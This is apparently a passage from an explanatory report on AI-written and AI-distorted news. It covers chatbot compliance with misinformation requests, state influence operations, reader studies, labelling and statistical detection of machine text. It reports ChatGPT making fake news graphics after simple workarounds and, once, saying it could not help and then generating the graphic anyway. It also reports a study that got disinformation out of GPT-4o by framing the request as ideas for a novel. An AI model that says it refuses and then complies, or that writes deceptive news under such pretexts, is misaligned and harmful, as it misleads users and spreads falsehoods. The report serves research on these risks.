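Khan and colleagues then put the names of other countries, cities and politicians into the same requests to cover 195 countries. With English requests, Llama complied 65.6% of the time for the United States and 83.3% for Eswatini, and it generally complied more often for poorer countries. Another model judged these responses, with about 90% accuracy. Khan and colleagues present the difference between countries as a bias in how models spread misinformation, but it may partly reflect missing information. Nothing in the requests indicates that the claim is false, and a model with little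 information about Eswatini has less basis for refusing. Some of the claims may even be true of the new country. When the models were given material from a fact-checking search, compliance fell by up to 53%, which also suggests that missing information contributed to the difference.

Separate safety filters caught fewer than half of these requests in most languages. Meta's Llama Guard 3, which screens requests before a model answers, flagged 43% of them in English and 9% in Igbo. Many requests didn't fit any of its categories of harm. One was for an article about full-time jobs falling throughout the Biden administration. That claim is misleading, but it doesn't defame anyone and isn't about how to vote.

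GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are old models, but newer ones don't seem much stricter. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulated a social network in which one model writes a post supporting a made-up claim and others respond. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to write the post for 13 of 540 claims and Claude Opus 5 for 3 of 540. The other eight models tested, including GPT-5.5, never refused. These refusal rates are about as low as those McCutcheon and Brogly found for small models writing fake headlines. But the researchers counted only explicit refusals, and a model may treat a made-up claim as less harmful than a false story about a real election.

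In summer 2026 the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV tested whether chatbots would create pictures of fake news posts, a related kind of deception. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*, CORRECTIV gave four chatbots eight false claims, including the resignation of the German chancellor, and asked for posts that looked like those of real news organisations. ChatGPT produced most of them immediately and the rest after simple workarounds. In one case it said it could not help with such a graphic, then generated it anyway. It would imitate the German news programme *Tagesschau* but not the BBC or *The New York Times*, so its protection seems to depend on the outlet. Gemini imitated the BBC and the *Times* as well, but less convincingly. Copilot added a small AI label to its pictures, and Meta AI refused to include the false claims.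 CORRECTIV warned that other prompts or outlets could give different results.

Chatbots handle questions about falsehoods much better than requests to write them, since a model can identify a claim as false and still write an article supporting it. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

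All of these tests start from a false claim, and none asks the model to slant a real article. Models would probably refuse that even less often, because an honest opinion editor might also ask for a story to be made more critical of the government.

### Operations that publish rewritten news

The clearest documented example of slanted rewriting is CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of websites that the security company Recorded Future described in May 2024. The network took articles from real news organisations, used a language model to rewrite them with a political slant, and published them on sites that looked like ordinary newspapers. Some generated text about the model's instructions was left in the published articles, including a remark about taking a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. Because the names, places and events came from real reporting, a reader who checked them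 would often find them accurate.

Recorded Future sells protection against such threats, so independent evidence is useful. A 2025 study by Clemson University researchers examined DC Weekly, a site linked to the same network. After the site began using OpenAI's models in September 2023, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, but people in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

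OpenAI has described several Iranian operations that used ChatGPT to write articles. Its *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes a group of accounts used to generate long articles about the American and British elections and short comments in English and Spanish. The company found the articles on five websites and the comments on more than a dozen fake profiles. Its *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes five more accounts used to generate a small number of articles and tweets for sites tied to known operations. Unlike outside researchers, OpenAI can see what its users request, but it can't see what people write with other companies' models or with models run on their own computers.

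A more recent operation got its articles into real publications. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian network that OpenAI calls "Bogus Bylines". The network invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American, with biographies and social media profiles. According to Wannenmacher's *Fake-Journalisten* (2026), written for the Austrian fact-checking organisation Mimikama, the operators gave ChatGPT a draft article and a publication's submission guidelines, and asked whether the draft met the guidelines and how to improve it. After approving the changes, they had ChatGPT write the email to the editor.

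OpenAI found nearly 100 articles or reposts under the seven names, in more than a dozen online outlets. The first appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026. The number rose sharply after the conflict between the United States and Iran escalated. Several outlets were small, but one had almost two million Facebook followers.

Wannenmacher notes that the total includes reposts, so it may count the same article more than once. Wannenmacher also notes that there is no evidence that all the articles contained false claims or that ChatGPT wrote them from start to finish. ChatGPT's documented role was mostly editing and correspondence. The proven deception was about who the authors were, and even a fully accurate article can mislead readers about that. Provenance detection would not settle that question, because it cannot reveal which person is behind a name.

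The same report covers a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", that ran what it called a research platform. Other sites publish machine-written news with no known link to a government. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that NewsGuard had identified 966 AI-generated news sites in 16 languages by 2024, many with generic names such as "iBusiness Day" that make them look like established outlets. The number of sites is weak evidence of harm, though, because it doesn't show how many people read them.

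### Distortion by mistake

Some of the best-known incidents were accidental. In December 2024, an Apple feature that uses AI to shorten phone notifications produced an alert, under the BBC's name, that the man charged with murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC had never reported it. A few weeks later, the feature produced another alert that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, when he had only won his semi-final. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025.

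Google has had a similar problem with headlines. In December 2025 *The Verge*, a technology news site, reported that Google Discover, a news feed on phones, was replacing some publishers' headlines with very short AI-written ones. One read "Steam Machine price revealed", above an *Ars Technica* article about a gaming device whose maker had not announced a price. The original headline had only told readers not to expect it to be priced like a console. The new headline was literally false, and readers would have blamed *Ars Technica* for it.

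Newsrooms make such mistakes themselves. In February 2026, *Ars Technica* withdrew an article that attributed quotations made up by an AI tool to a real person.

Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries examined more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, Germany's international broadcaster and one of the participants, reports in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. The journalists also judged sourcing, context and whether an answer separated fact from opinion, so the figure doesn't mean that 45% of the answers contained a false statement. The 2025 figure covers answers to questions, not rewritten articles.

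### How much newspaper text is machine-written?

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles through Pangram, a commercial detector for machine-written text. The articles were published online by 1,528 American newspapers between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and another 4.0% as a mixture of human and machine writing, for a total of about 9%.

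The share varied a great deal:

| Group of articles | Flagged as partly or fully AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Smaller newspapers | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |
| Opinion pieces in three leading national papers | 4.6% |
| Other articles in the same three papers | 0.7% |

Weather had the highest average AI score of any topic, at 27.7%, and war and conflict had one of the lowest, at 4.3%. In the three national papers (*The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*), much of the flagged opinion writing came from guests such as politicians and executives, and the detector hardly ever flagged regular columnists.

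To check whether newspapers disclose AI use, Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven included a disclosure. They found no public AI policy for 186 of the newspapers, and two had policies that prohibited AI use.

False positives are unlikely to explain much of the 9%. Pangram flagged five (0.1%) of 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT's release, which should contain almost no AI writing. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 newspaper articles. It flagged roughly 17,000. The rate could be higher for routine local reports than for national opinion pieces, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. Several of the paper's authors work for Pangram's maker, but an independent study also found a low false-positive rate of 0.08%.

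Another detector, GPTZero, gave the same label to 98.4% of the articles that Pangram labeled human, but to only 78.4% of those it labeled AI-generated. Russell and colleagues think this is probably because the detectors treat mixed texts differently. The total is more reliable than the label on any single article, and they warn against using their results to accuse individual journalists.

The count cannot show what the AI did. A mixed article might be a reporter's own work with a few paragraphs that a chatbot polished, or a chatbot's draft that an editor partly rewrote. The count also doesn't include all AI-generated text. In one article that Pangram labelled as human, a quotation from a source appeared to be AI-generated, and the reporter may not have known.

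It also cannot show whether an article is true, so Russell and colleagues manually checked 100 articles from the AI-generated group and 100 from the human group. They found at least one unsupported or false claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human ones, typically an invented quotation, a wrong statistic or a wrong date. The difference is concerning, but AI may not have caused all of it, because flagged articles come disproportionately from small newspapers, which may also have fewer editors to catch mistakes.

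Above all, the count does not measure deception. One newspaper group relied on AI for most of its weather reports and disclosed this. By contrast, an outlet called *Argonaut* appeared to consist entirely of AI-generated articles by reporters who did not exist. Pangram can flag both kinds of article, so telling them apart requires looking into who published them and what readers were told.

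## Do readers notice, and does a misleading headline mislead them?

A misleading headline can distort what people remember about an article even after they have read it, although the measured effects are modest. Most people can't tell machine-written news from human writing, but a small study suggests that people who often write with language models can do so very well. Some experiments showed participants only a headline and others a whole article, which matters because the article can correct its headline.

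### When people read the article too

In the first of two experiments by Ecker and colleagues, students at the University of Western Australia each read two factual articles and two opinion pieces. One factual article, described in Konnikova's *How Headlines Change the Way We Think* (2014), reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in the past year but fallen by 10% over the decade. The article explained that the rise was an anomaly. Some students saw it under the headline "Downward trend in burglary rate" and others under "Number of burglaries going up". The second headline is accurate, but it stresses the less important figure.

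According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, the 51 students then took a surprise quiz, and those who had seen a misleading headline on a factual article scored 46% on average, compared with 58% for the others. Their conclusions were less affected, as students predicted that the crime rate would fall the following year whichever headline they had seen.

The opinion pieces produced the opposite pattern. One contrasted a citizen's worries about genetically modified food with a scientist's view that it was safe. The headlines had no effect on memory, but students who saw "GM foods may pose long-term health risks" predicted far higher public-health costs than the evidence justified. Konnikova concludes that subtle misdirection does more damage than blatant misdirection, because readers notice and correct for the blatant kind. This is plausible, but the experiment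 didn't isolate subtlety, since the factual and opinion articles also differed in other ways.

The second experiment tested whether a headline could affect the impression made by a photograph. Another 47 students read crime reports, each with a picture of someone involved. They rated the victim's face more negatively when the headline was about the criminal, and the criminal's face more positively when the headline was about the victim. This happened even though the caption and the article both made clear who was in the picture.

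Ecker and colleagues offer two explanations: a headline biases readers towards one interpretation of what follows, and readers then struggle to update their memory when the article contradicts it. They tested small samples of students, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain.

Two larger experiments also found that misleading headlines reduce what people learn from an article. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* (Carcioppolo, Lun and McFarlane, 2022) compared accurate headlines with exaggerated ones and ones phrased as questions. Some participants saw only the headline and others the full article. The first experiment, with 629 participants, used a *Cosmopolitan* story headlined "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer", although the research had found only a modest increase in risk. With an accurate headline, people who read the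 article scored an average of 0.73 higher on a three-question memory test than people who saw only the headline. With the exaggerated headline, reading the article made practically no difference.

That result did not recur in the second experiment, which had 1,674 participants and three different stories. This time, reading the article helped people who had seen an exaggerated headline, but they still did worse than people who had read the same article under an accurate headline. They scored 0.19 points out of 3 lower on memory, or about 6 percentage points, and 0.17 points lower on questions that required them to apply what they had read.

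One of the exaggerated headlines in that experiment was "For the first time, researchers eliminated HIV from the genomes of living animals", which misled by leaving out that the treatment had worked in only 30% of the test mice.

These scores don't show exactly how many people came to believe something false. In the second experiment, Carcioppolo and colleagues counted "I do not know" as a wrong answer, so a low score could mean that a reader was misled or just unsure. The type of headline didn't change participants' sense of their own risk in either experiment.

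### Why clickbait can have no measurable effect

Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020), in *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*, seem to contradict these findings. They gave participants the same CNN Money story about American jobs figures under one of four headlines:

| | Plain | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Favours Republicans | "Trump economic policies working" | "Democrats won't like this economic news: Trump policies working!" |
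| Favours Democrats | "Trump economic policies not working" | "Republicans won't like this economic news: Trump policies not working!" |

After reading the story, participants rated their feelings towards both parties and their trust in the media, and answered three factual questions about the article. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and had complete data from 1,608 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 1,303 recruited through a Facebook advertisement. The clickbait headlines had no measurable effect on polarisation, trust or learning in either group.

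Both sets of results can be true because the experiments changed different things. Ecker's two burglary headlines lead readers to expect different facts. Munger's plain and clickbait headlines make the same claim, and the clickbait version only adds that the other party will dislike it. A headline can seek attention without stating or implying anything false about its article, so it may not cause readers to misremember what the article said.

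The factual questions were also about the unemployment rate, employment and wage growth, none of which the headlines mentioned. "Working" and "not working" can't both be fair summaries of one neutral story, so at least one pair of headlines probably misrepresented it. But Munger and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they thought the policies were working, the belief such a headline would be most likely to change.

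The samples were less informative than their size suggests. When participants had to click the headline to open the story, 31% of the Facebook group dropped out, compared with 6% of the Mechanical Turk group. The people who left may have been the least experienced internet users, whom the researchers particularly wanted to study. In the summary of a talk about the work, Munger called the Mechanical Turk sample "essentially useless" because it included nobody with low digital literacy.

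An effect might also appear only later. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes five experiments that used headlines alone and followed people over time. Headlines that began with a word such as "Shocking!" made people suspicious at first, but belief grew as they forgot why they had doubted the claim. Munger's participants answered questions straight after reading, which was too early to detect such a change.

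### When people see only the headline

Many people never open the article. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) cites estimates that 59% of links shared on Twitter were never clicked, and that people forwarded roughly 75% of news links on Facebook without clicking them first. These are percentages of links rather than readers, but they suggest that headlines often circulate without the article text that could correct them. In Carcioppolo's second experiment, people who saw only an exaggerated headline or a question had the lowest memory scores, at about 1.1 out of 3.

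*Can AI Debias the News?* used language models to make slanted headlines more neutral and showed them to readers without the articles. Conservatives became more receptive to the news, and liberals did not become less receptive. Although the aim was to reduce bias, the experiment also shows that a model can change readers' judgements by rewording a headline. According to the paper, the effect may be weaker for full articles, where readers have more to judge and may notice that the headline and the text have different slants.

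People notice some misleading headlines. AdNews' *Trust in news is being eroded by clickbait headlines* (2026) describes a study in which 55 Australian adults submitted 1,564 items of online content and judged 322 of them false, misleading or untrustworthy. More than two-thirds of these were text, especially headlines seen on social media, and mainstream outlets were among the most common sources. However, the participants were told to look for such content, and the figures don't show how many misleading headlines they missed.

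### Can people tell that a machine wrote the news?

Most people can't reliably tell whether a machine wrote a text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of how well people identify AI-generated content. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers were not confident that people did better than chance. The table compares several earlier results for text, summarised in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), with the best recent evidence on articles. Guessing would score about 50%.

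| Who judged what | Correct |
|---|---|
| 4,600 people, self-descriptions | 50–52% |
| Readers of poetry | 46.6% |
| People given training, text by GPT-3 | about 55% |
| Four people with little experience of writing with AI, full articles | about 52% |
| Five people who often write with AI, full articles | about 95% |

The last two rows come from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's 2025 paper, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*. They took 30 articles from publications such as the Associated Press and *The New York Times*, and had GPT-4o write another 30 with the same titles, subtitles and approximate lengths. The four inexperienced readers flagged 56.7% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart, yet they rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5. The five frequent users flagged 92.7%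 of the machine-written articles and only 3.3% of the human ones, without any training or feedback.

Inexperienced readers treated unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of machine writing, which led them to flag many human articles. The frequent users instead recognised words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", as well as formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human reporters keep writing "says", while models often use "notes" or "explains" for variety.

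Russell and colleagues repeated the test with articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro, and with versions that a model had paraphrased or rewritten to seem more human. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong only once. Individuals were less dependable. One caught at least 87% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% of those by o1-pro and none of those rewritten to seem human.

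Even a good individual judge would make many false accusations if machine-written articles were uncommon. Suppose 90 of 1,000 newspaper articles are machine-written. A reader who matched the frequent users' average rates in the first round would correctly flag about 83 of them and wrongly flag about 30 of the other 910, so more than a quarter of the accusations would be false.

This evidence comes from only nine people. The first frequent user did nearly perfectly, and the researchers then looked for four more with similar backgrounds, who also all did well. That makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't show how common the skill is. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may write differently.

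In a much larger study, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people rated short news fragments on two scales, one for whether a human or a machine wrote them and one for whether they were legitimate or fake. Human and machine text received almost the same average authorship scores for all six models tested, including small ones that anyone can download.

Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell machine-written text from human writing. This agrees with most earlier work, but the study adds less certainty than its number of participants suggests. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If participants saw each fragment about equally often, only around 46 of the 2,318 judgements concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, because 1,054 people who each rated at least five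 fragments would have made at least 5,270 judgements, not 2,318. The study also used older models, the newest being GPT-4o.

Two of its other findings are worth testing further. People who said they were familiar with fake news judged authorship more accurately. Accuracy also improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments, then declined after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". Someone checking a whole news feed may therefore become less accurate as they go.

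Headlines contain far fewer clues than articles do about whether a machine wrote them. The two journalists who read machine-written Italian headlines for Nissim and colleagues noticed that the models often wrote a key phrase, a colon and then an explanation, as in "The Moon is shrinking: earthquakes and landslides threaten future human missions". The models also included more details, whereas editors usually choose the one detail most likely to attract readers. But human editors use colons too, and nobody tested whether readers could use these patterns to tell if a machine wrote a single headline.

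### Can people tell that a rewritten article is false?

Recognising a machine's style would not reveal whether its claims are true. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, tested whether readers could tell true from fake in full articles. They had GPT-4o rewrite ten true South African news stories to include disinformation without changing their tone or length, telling the model that they needed ideas for a novel. One true story reported that a police commissioner had accused senior colleagues of working with criminals. The fake version added anonymous insiders who blamed the accusation on a personal grudge.

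The 89 participants each rated all 20 articles from 1 ("definitely fake news") to 5 ("definitely true news"). Schlippe and colleagues report how far these ratings were from the ideal answers, and the average ratings can be calculated from their figures.

| Participants | True articles | Fake versions |
|---|---|---|
| 56 South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| 33 people from other countries | 2.92 | 3.19 |
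| Everyone | 3.26 | 3.38 |

Both groups found the fake versions slightly more believable than the originals. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that participants could tell true from false. South Africans judged the true articles more accurately, mainly because they trusted all the articles more, which also made them worse at spotting the fakes. The study used only ten stories and mostly young participants, so it can't give a general success rate. But a reader who has only the text has little chance of knowing whether an anonymous insider exists.

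Machine-written falsehoods are not always more convincing than human ones. Readers rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than the human originals, but in an online experiment described by The Decoder, people rated a model's fake news articles as slightly less accurate than those written by humans. About 12% of participants in that experiment were willing to share the articles, whether a model or a human had written them.

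### What an "AI-generated" label does to belief

A label can tell readers what they can't work out from the text, and many people want one. In the surveys that Russell and colleagues cite in their study of American newspapers, 76% of Americans said it was important to them to know whether a text is AI-generated, and 56% said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew an AI had written it.

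In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested "AI-generated" labels on headlines alone, in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first experiment, one group saw no labels, another saw labels on all the AI-generated headlines, and a third saw them on only half. Some participants also saw human-written headlines wrongly labeled as AI-generated.

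Labelling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate and feel less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines* reports that the effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "False".

A label that lowers belief in everything doesn't help readers tell true headlines from false ones. In a made-up example, people rate a true headline at 60 out of 100 for accuracy and a false one at 40. If the label takes three points off each, the gap is still 20 points, and a newsroom that discloses its use of AI has lost some of its readers' trust. Longoni, Pennycook and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in two experiments with 4,034 Americans. When people read that an AI had written a headline, they were more likely to reject it,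 so they were right more often about false headlines but wrong more often about true ones.

Altay and Gilardi attribute the distrust to readers assuming that "AI-generated" means no human was involved. Their second experiment tested this by giving participants different definitions of the label. Some of these described only a minor role for AI, according to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*. But readers of full articles may interpret a label differently. In a study described in PsyPost's *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests*, many participants assumed a human had been involved even when the article had a "by AI" byline.

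Lower accuracy ratings don't necessarily make a text less persuasive. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. Labels named an AI as the author of some messages and a human expert as the author of others. The messages shifted participants' views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels made no difference to how far their views shifted.

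## Can software tell that a news text was written by a machine?

Software can recognise most machine-written news articles with very few false alarms if it was trained on text from similar models. It does far better than most people, who could not reliably tell human from machine text in studies such as the one by Loth and colleagues. Software is much worse at recognising machine-written headlines, because detectors add up small clues from each word and a headline has only about a dozen.

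### Scores from word probabilities

The simplest detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, since models favour likely words and people surprise them more often. The log-likelihood score is the average logarithm of each token's probability, given the tokens before it:

s(x) = (1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

The score is negative, and a score closer to zero means a more predictable text. The detector labels a text as machine-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. Suppose a model gives the words of "Headache days fall slightly" these invented probabilities:

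| Word | Probability | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| "Headache" | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| "days" | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| "fall" | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| "slightly" | 0.05 | −3.00 |

The average is −2.88. If the writer had chosen "dip", with a probability of 0.01, and the other probabilities had stayed the same, the score would have been −3.45, almost 0.6 lower. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, calculated the same score for real passages of 200 tokens and found an average of −3.46 for human text and −3.00 for machine text. In a four-word text, then, the choice of one word can change the score by more than the average difference between human and machine text.

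Other detectors use the probabilities differently. Log-rank uses each word's position in the model's ranking of likely words, so a word ranked second counts as predictable even if its probability is low. DetectGPT makes small changes to the text and checks whether they lower its probability. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (Gehring and Paaßen, 2025) explains that machine text tends to be near a local peak of the model's probability, so most changes make it less likely. Binoculars compares how improbable a text is under one model with how improbable a related model's predictions are under that same model. This helps with unusual subjects, which make a text improbable whether a person or a machine wrote it.

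These methods need no labelled examples. They also work without a watermark, which only the developer of the writing model can add.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns to distinguish human from machine text by training on examples of both. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) describe the usual method in *Hitting a Moving Target*. Developers collect texts written before 2022, have a language model rewrite each one, and train a network to tell the originals from the rewrites. Because each pair has the same content, the classifier can't succeed just by learning which topics people write about. Pangram, the commercial detector used in the audit of American newspapers, was trained on millions of texts.

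*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram and three other detectors on six genres. The news portion had 300 human articles, averaging about 460 words, and versions by four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The table gives each detector's AUROC on news, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human one (0.5 is equivalent to guessing).

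| Detector | AUROC on news, lowest and highest of four models |
|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.9999 to 1.0000 |
| OriginalityAI | 0.9994 to 1.0000 |
| GPTZero | 0.9867 to 0.9950 |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 0.3957 to 0.4708 |

The open-source classifier, trained on text from the much older GPT-2, did worse than guessing. The three commercial products did well, and according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*, none wrongly flagged more than about 1% of the longer human texts.

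Later tests with newer models support this. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 recent machine texts, including news articles, and neither made a mistake. With only 200 human texts, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. For version 4, released later in 2026, Pangram's maker claims a true-positive rate of 99.66% and a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, as reported in The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake per 24,000 documents*.

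General-purpose chatbots used to be poor detectors, but the best ones have caught up with specialized tools. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave ten models the same prompt and 36,427 documents from 24 collections. The specialized detector Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One author works for Pangram's maker, though the results are not especially favorable to the company. GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

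Chatbots may have been trained on some of these public collections, so Desai and colleagues also used 1,000 news articles published after all the tested models were released. The models' labels matched Pangram's on 93% to 98% of these articles, and the models flagged as machine-written between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram labeled human. Nobody knows whether people or machines wrote these articles, so the figures measure agreement and can't be used to tell which detector was right.

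### Why a headline is so hard

In a simple model, machine text becomes easier to detect as it gets longer. Suppose each token's score averages 0.2 standard deviations higher in machine text than in human text, where the standard deviation measures the random variation in a single token's score. Over n independent tokens, these differences add up to 0.2n, while the random variation partly cancels out and grows only as √n. The separation between human and machine text is therefore 0.2n / √n, or 0.2√n.

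To keep the false-positive rate at 5%, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the human average. The share of machine text that exceeds it is

true-positive rate = Φ(0.2√n − 1.645)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. For 12 tokens, 0.2√12 is about 0.69, and Φ(−0.95) is about 17%.

| Tokens | Detected at 5% false positives | Detected at 1% false positives |
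|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17% | 5% |
| 50 | 41% | 18% |
| 100 | 64% | 37% |
| 200 | 88% | 69% |
| 400 | 99% | 95% |

A detector that is nearly perfect on a 400-token article would miss five out of six machine-written headlines. If 90 of 1,000 headlines were machine-written, it would flag about 15 of them and about 45 of the 910 human-written ones, so most of the headlines it flagged would be human-written.

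Tokens in real text aren't independent, because unusual words often appear together, so a text provides less evidence than its length suggests. Janga and Zhan tested how length affects detection by cutting passages from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews to between 10 and 200 tokens. Two small open-weight models wrote the machine versions. The table shows how much machine text each detector caught when its threshold allowed about 5% false positives.

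| Tokens | Log-likelihood | Log-rank | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 4.6% | 13.0% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 21.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 37.0% | 59.1% |

At 10 tokens, the log-likelihood detector flagged 3.7% of the machine passages and 4.8% of the human ones, so it was useless. Binoculars was the best at every length, but its 59% slightly overstates its performance because it also flagged 6.8% of the human passages in that run. On news alone, it caught 13.5% of machine passages at 50 tokens. The collection had too few long news texts for a reliable figure at 200 tokens.

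### Thresholds for each length

A threshold that works for articles can't simply be reused for headlines. Short texts have more variable scores, so more human ones exceed the threshold by chance. When Janga and Zhan set the Binoculars threshold on 200-token passages and applied it to 10-token ones, the false-positive rate rose from about 5% to 29%. The log-likelihood detector, by contrast, gives human text lower scores on average when it is short, probably because a model has little context for predicting the opening words. The same procedure therefore gave a false-positive rate of only 1%, but the detector missed nearly all the machine text.

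Their solution is to compare each text only with human texts of the same length. If m human texts are available, the detector calculates

p = (1 + number of human texts scoring at least as high) / (m + 1)

and flags the text if p is 0.05 or less. With 999 human headlines, for example, a headline that scores at least as high as all but 29 of them gets a p of 30/1,000, or 0.03, and the detector flags it. Over 300 random divisions of the data, this kept the average false-positive rate between 4.9% and 5.1% at every length. The guarantee holds only if the new text comes from the same mixture as the comparison texts. At 50 tokens, one log-likelihood threshold for all three sources wrongly flagged 13.2% of the human Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of the news.

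A detector with correct thresholds can still miss much of the machine text, so Janga and Zhan added a rule for when it should give no verdict. They estimate the share of machine text that the detector catches at each length. If even the upper end of the estimate is below the user's chosen minimum, the detector reports insufficient evidence for every text of that length. With a minimum of 80%, all three detectors abstained at every length tested. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars gave verdicts, and only at 200 tokens. Janga and Zhan estimate that the log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine text, assuming the clues continued to accumulate at the same rate.

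### Could a better detector judge one headline?

These three detectors are weak by current standards, and a stronger one might extract more evidence from each word. If each token shifted the score by a full standard deviation instead of 0.2, the simple model above would give 97% detection from 12 tokens. Ren and colleagues found that classifiers could separate human and machine text almost perfectly from a single sentence when the training examples came from the same source and generating model. But they used sentences from scientific abstracts, which are usually longer than headlines, and a platform rarely has such closely matched training examples.

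Jabarian and Imas found that the commercial detector Pangram did well even on passages of under 50 words, while its competitors OriginalityAI and GPTZero did not. But Pangram isn't offered for single headlines, since version 3.1 requires at least 75 words, the length of about six headlines (Pangram, 2026).

A classifier can also wrongly label human text as machine-written because it is short. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained one on Kazakh texts in which the machine passages were shorter than the human ones. It wrongly flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages, but 24.4% of human passages cut to their first 50 words.

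There is also a limit that no detector can overcome, because a person and a model can write exactly the same headline. Ren and colleagues express this as an upper bound on accuracy, averaged equally over human and machine texts:

accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0 if people and machines produce every possible text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. If TV were 0.4 for headlines, no detector could exceed 70% accuracy when half the headlines are machine-written. Nobody has measured it for headlines, but it may be low for short factual ones such as "Headache days dip in drug trial", which leave little room for a personal style.

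### Do machine headlines look different?

Some of the large differences measured between human and machine headlines may have little to do with who wrote them. *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset* (Babalola, Ojokoh and Boyinbode, 2025) compares the vocabulary of 510 negative headlines written by the model LLaMA 3 with that of 66 live headlines from a news website, after removing common function words such as "the".

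| Share of remaining words | Machine headlines | Live headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Proper nouns | 0.5% | 15.4% |
| Other nouns | 61.3% | 51.3% |
| Adjectives | 14.9% | 10.2% |
| Numbers | 0% | 2.9% |

A missing name or number may be a poor sign that a machine wrote a headline. The researchers had asked the model for general negativity that was "not specific to any group or segment of society", in about eight words, and had given it no events to report, so it had no reason to name anyone. The live headlines described real events and weren't all negative. A model that summarises an article about a court case will usually name the defendant, as a journalist would.

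Babalola and colleagues also report that the machine headlines were more predictable, with a perplexity of 1.16 compared with 1.22 for the live ones. Both figures are implausibly low. They would mean that a simple model of three-word sequences could predict nearly every next word, so the calculation may contain an error. A fair comparison would require journalists and models to write headlines for the same articles, as in the Italian test by Nissim and colleagues.

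### Edited text

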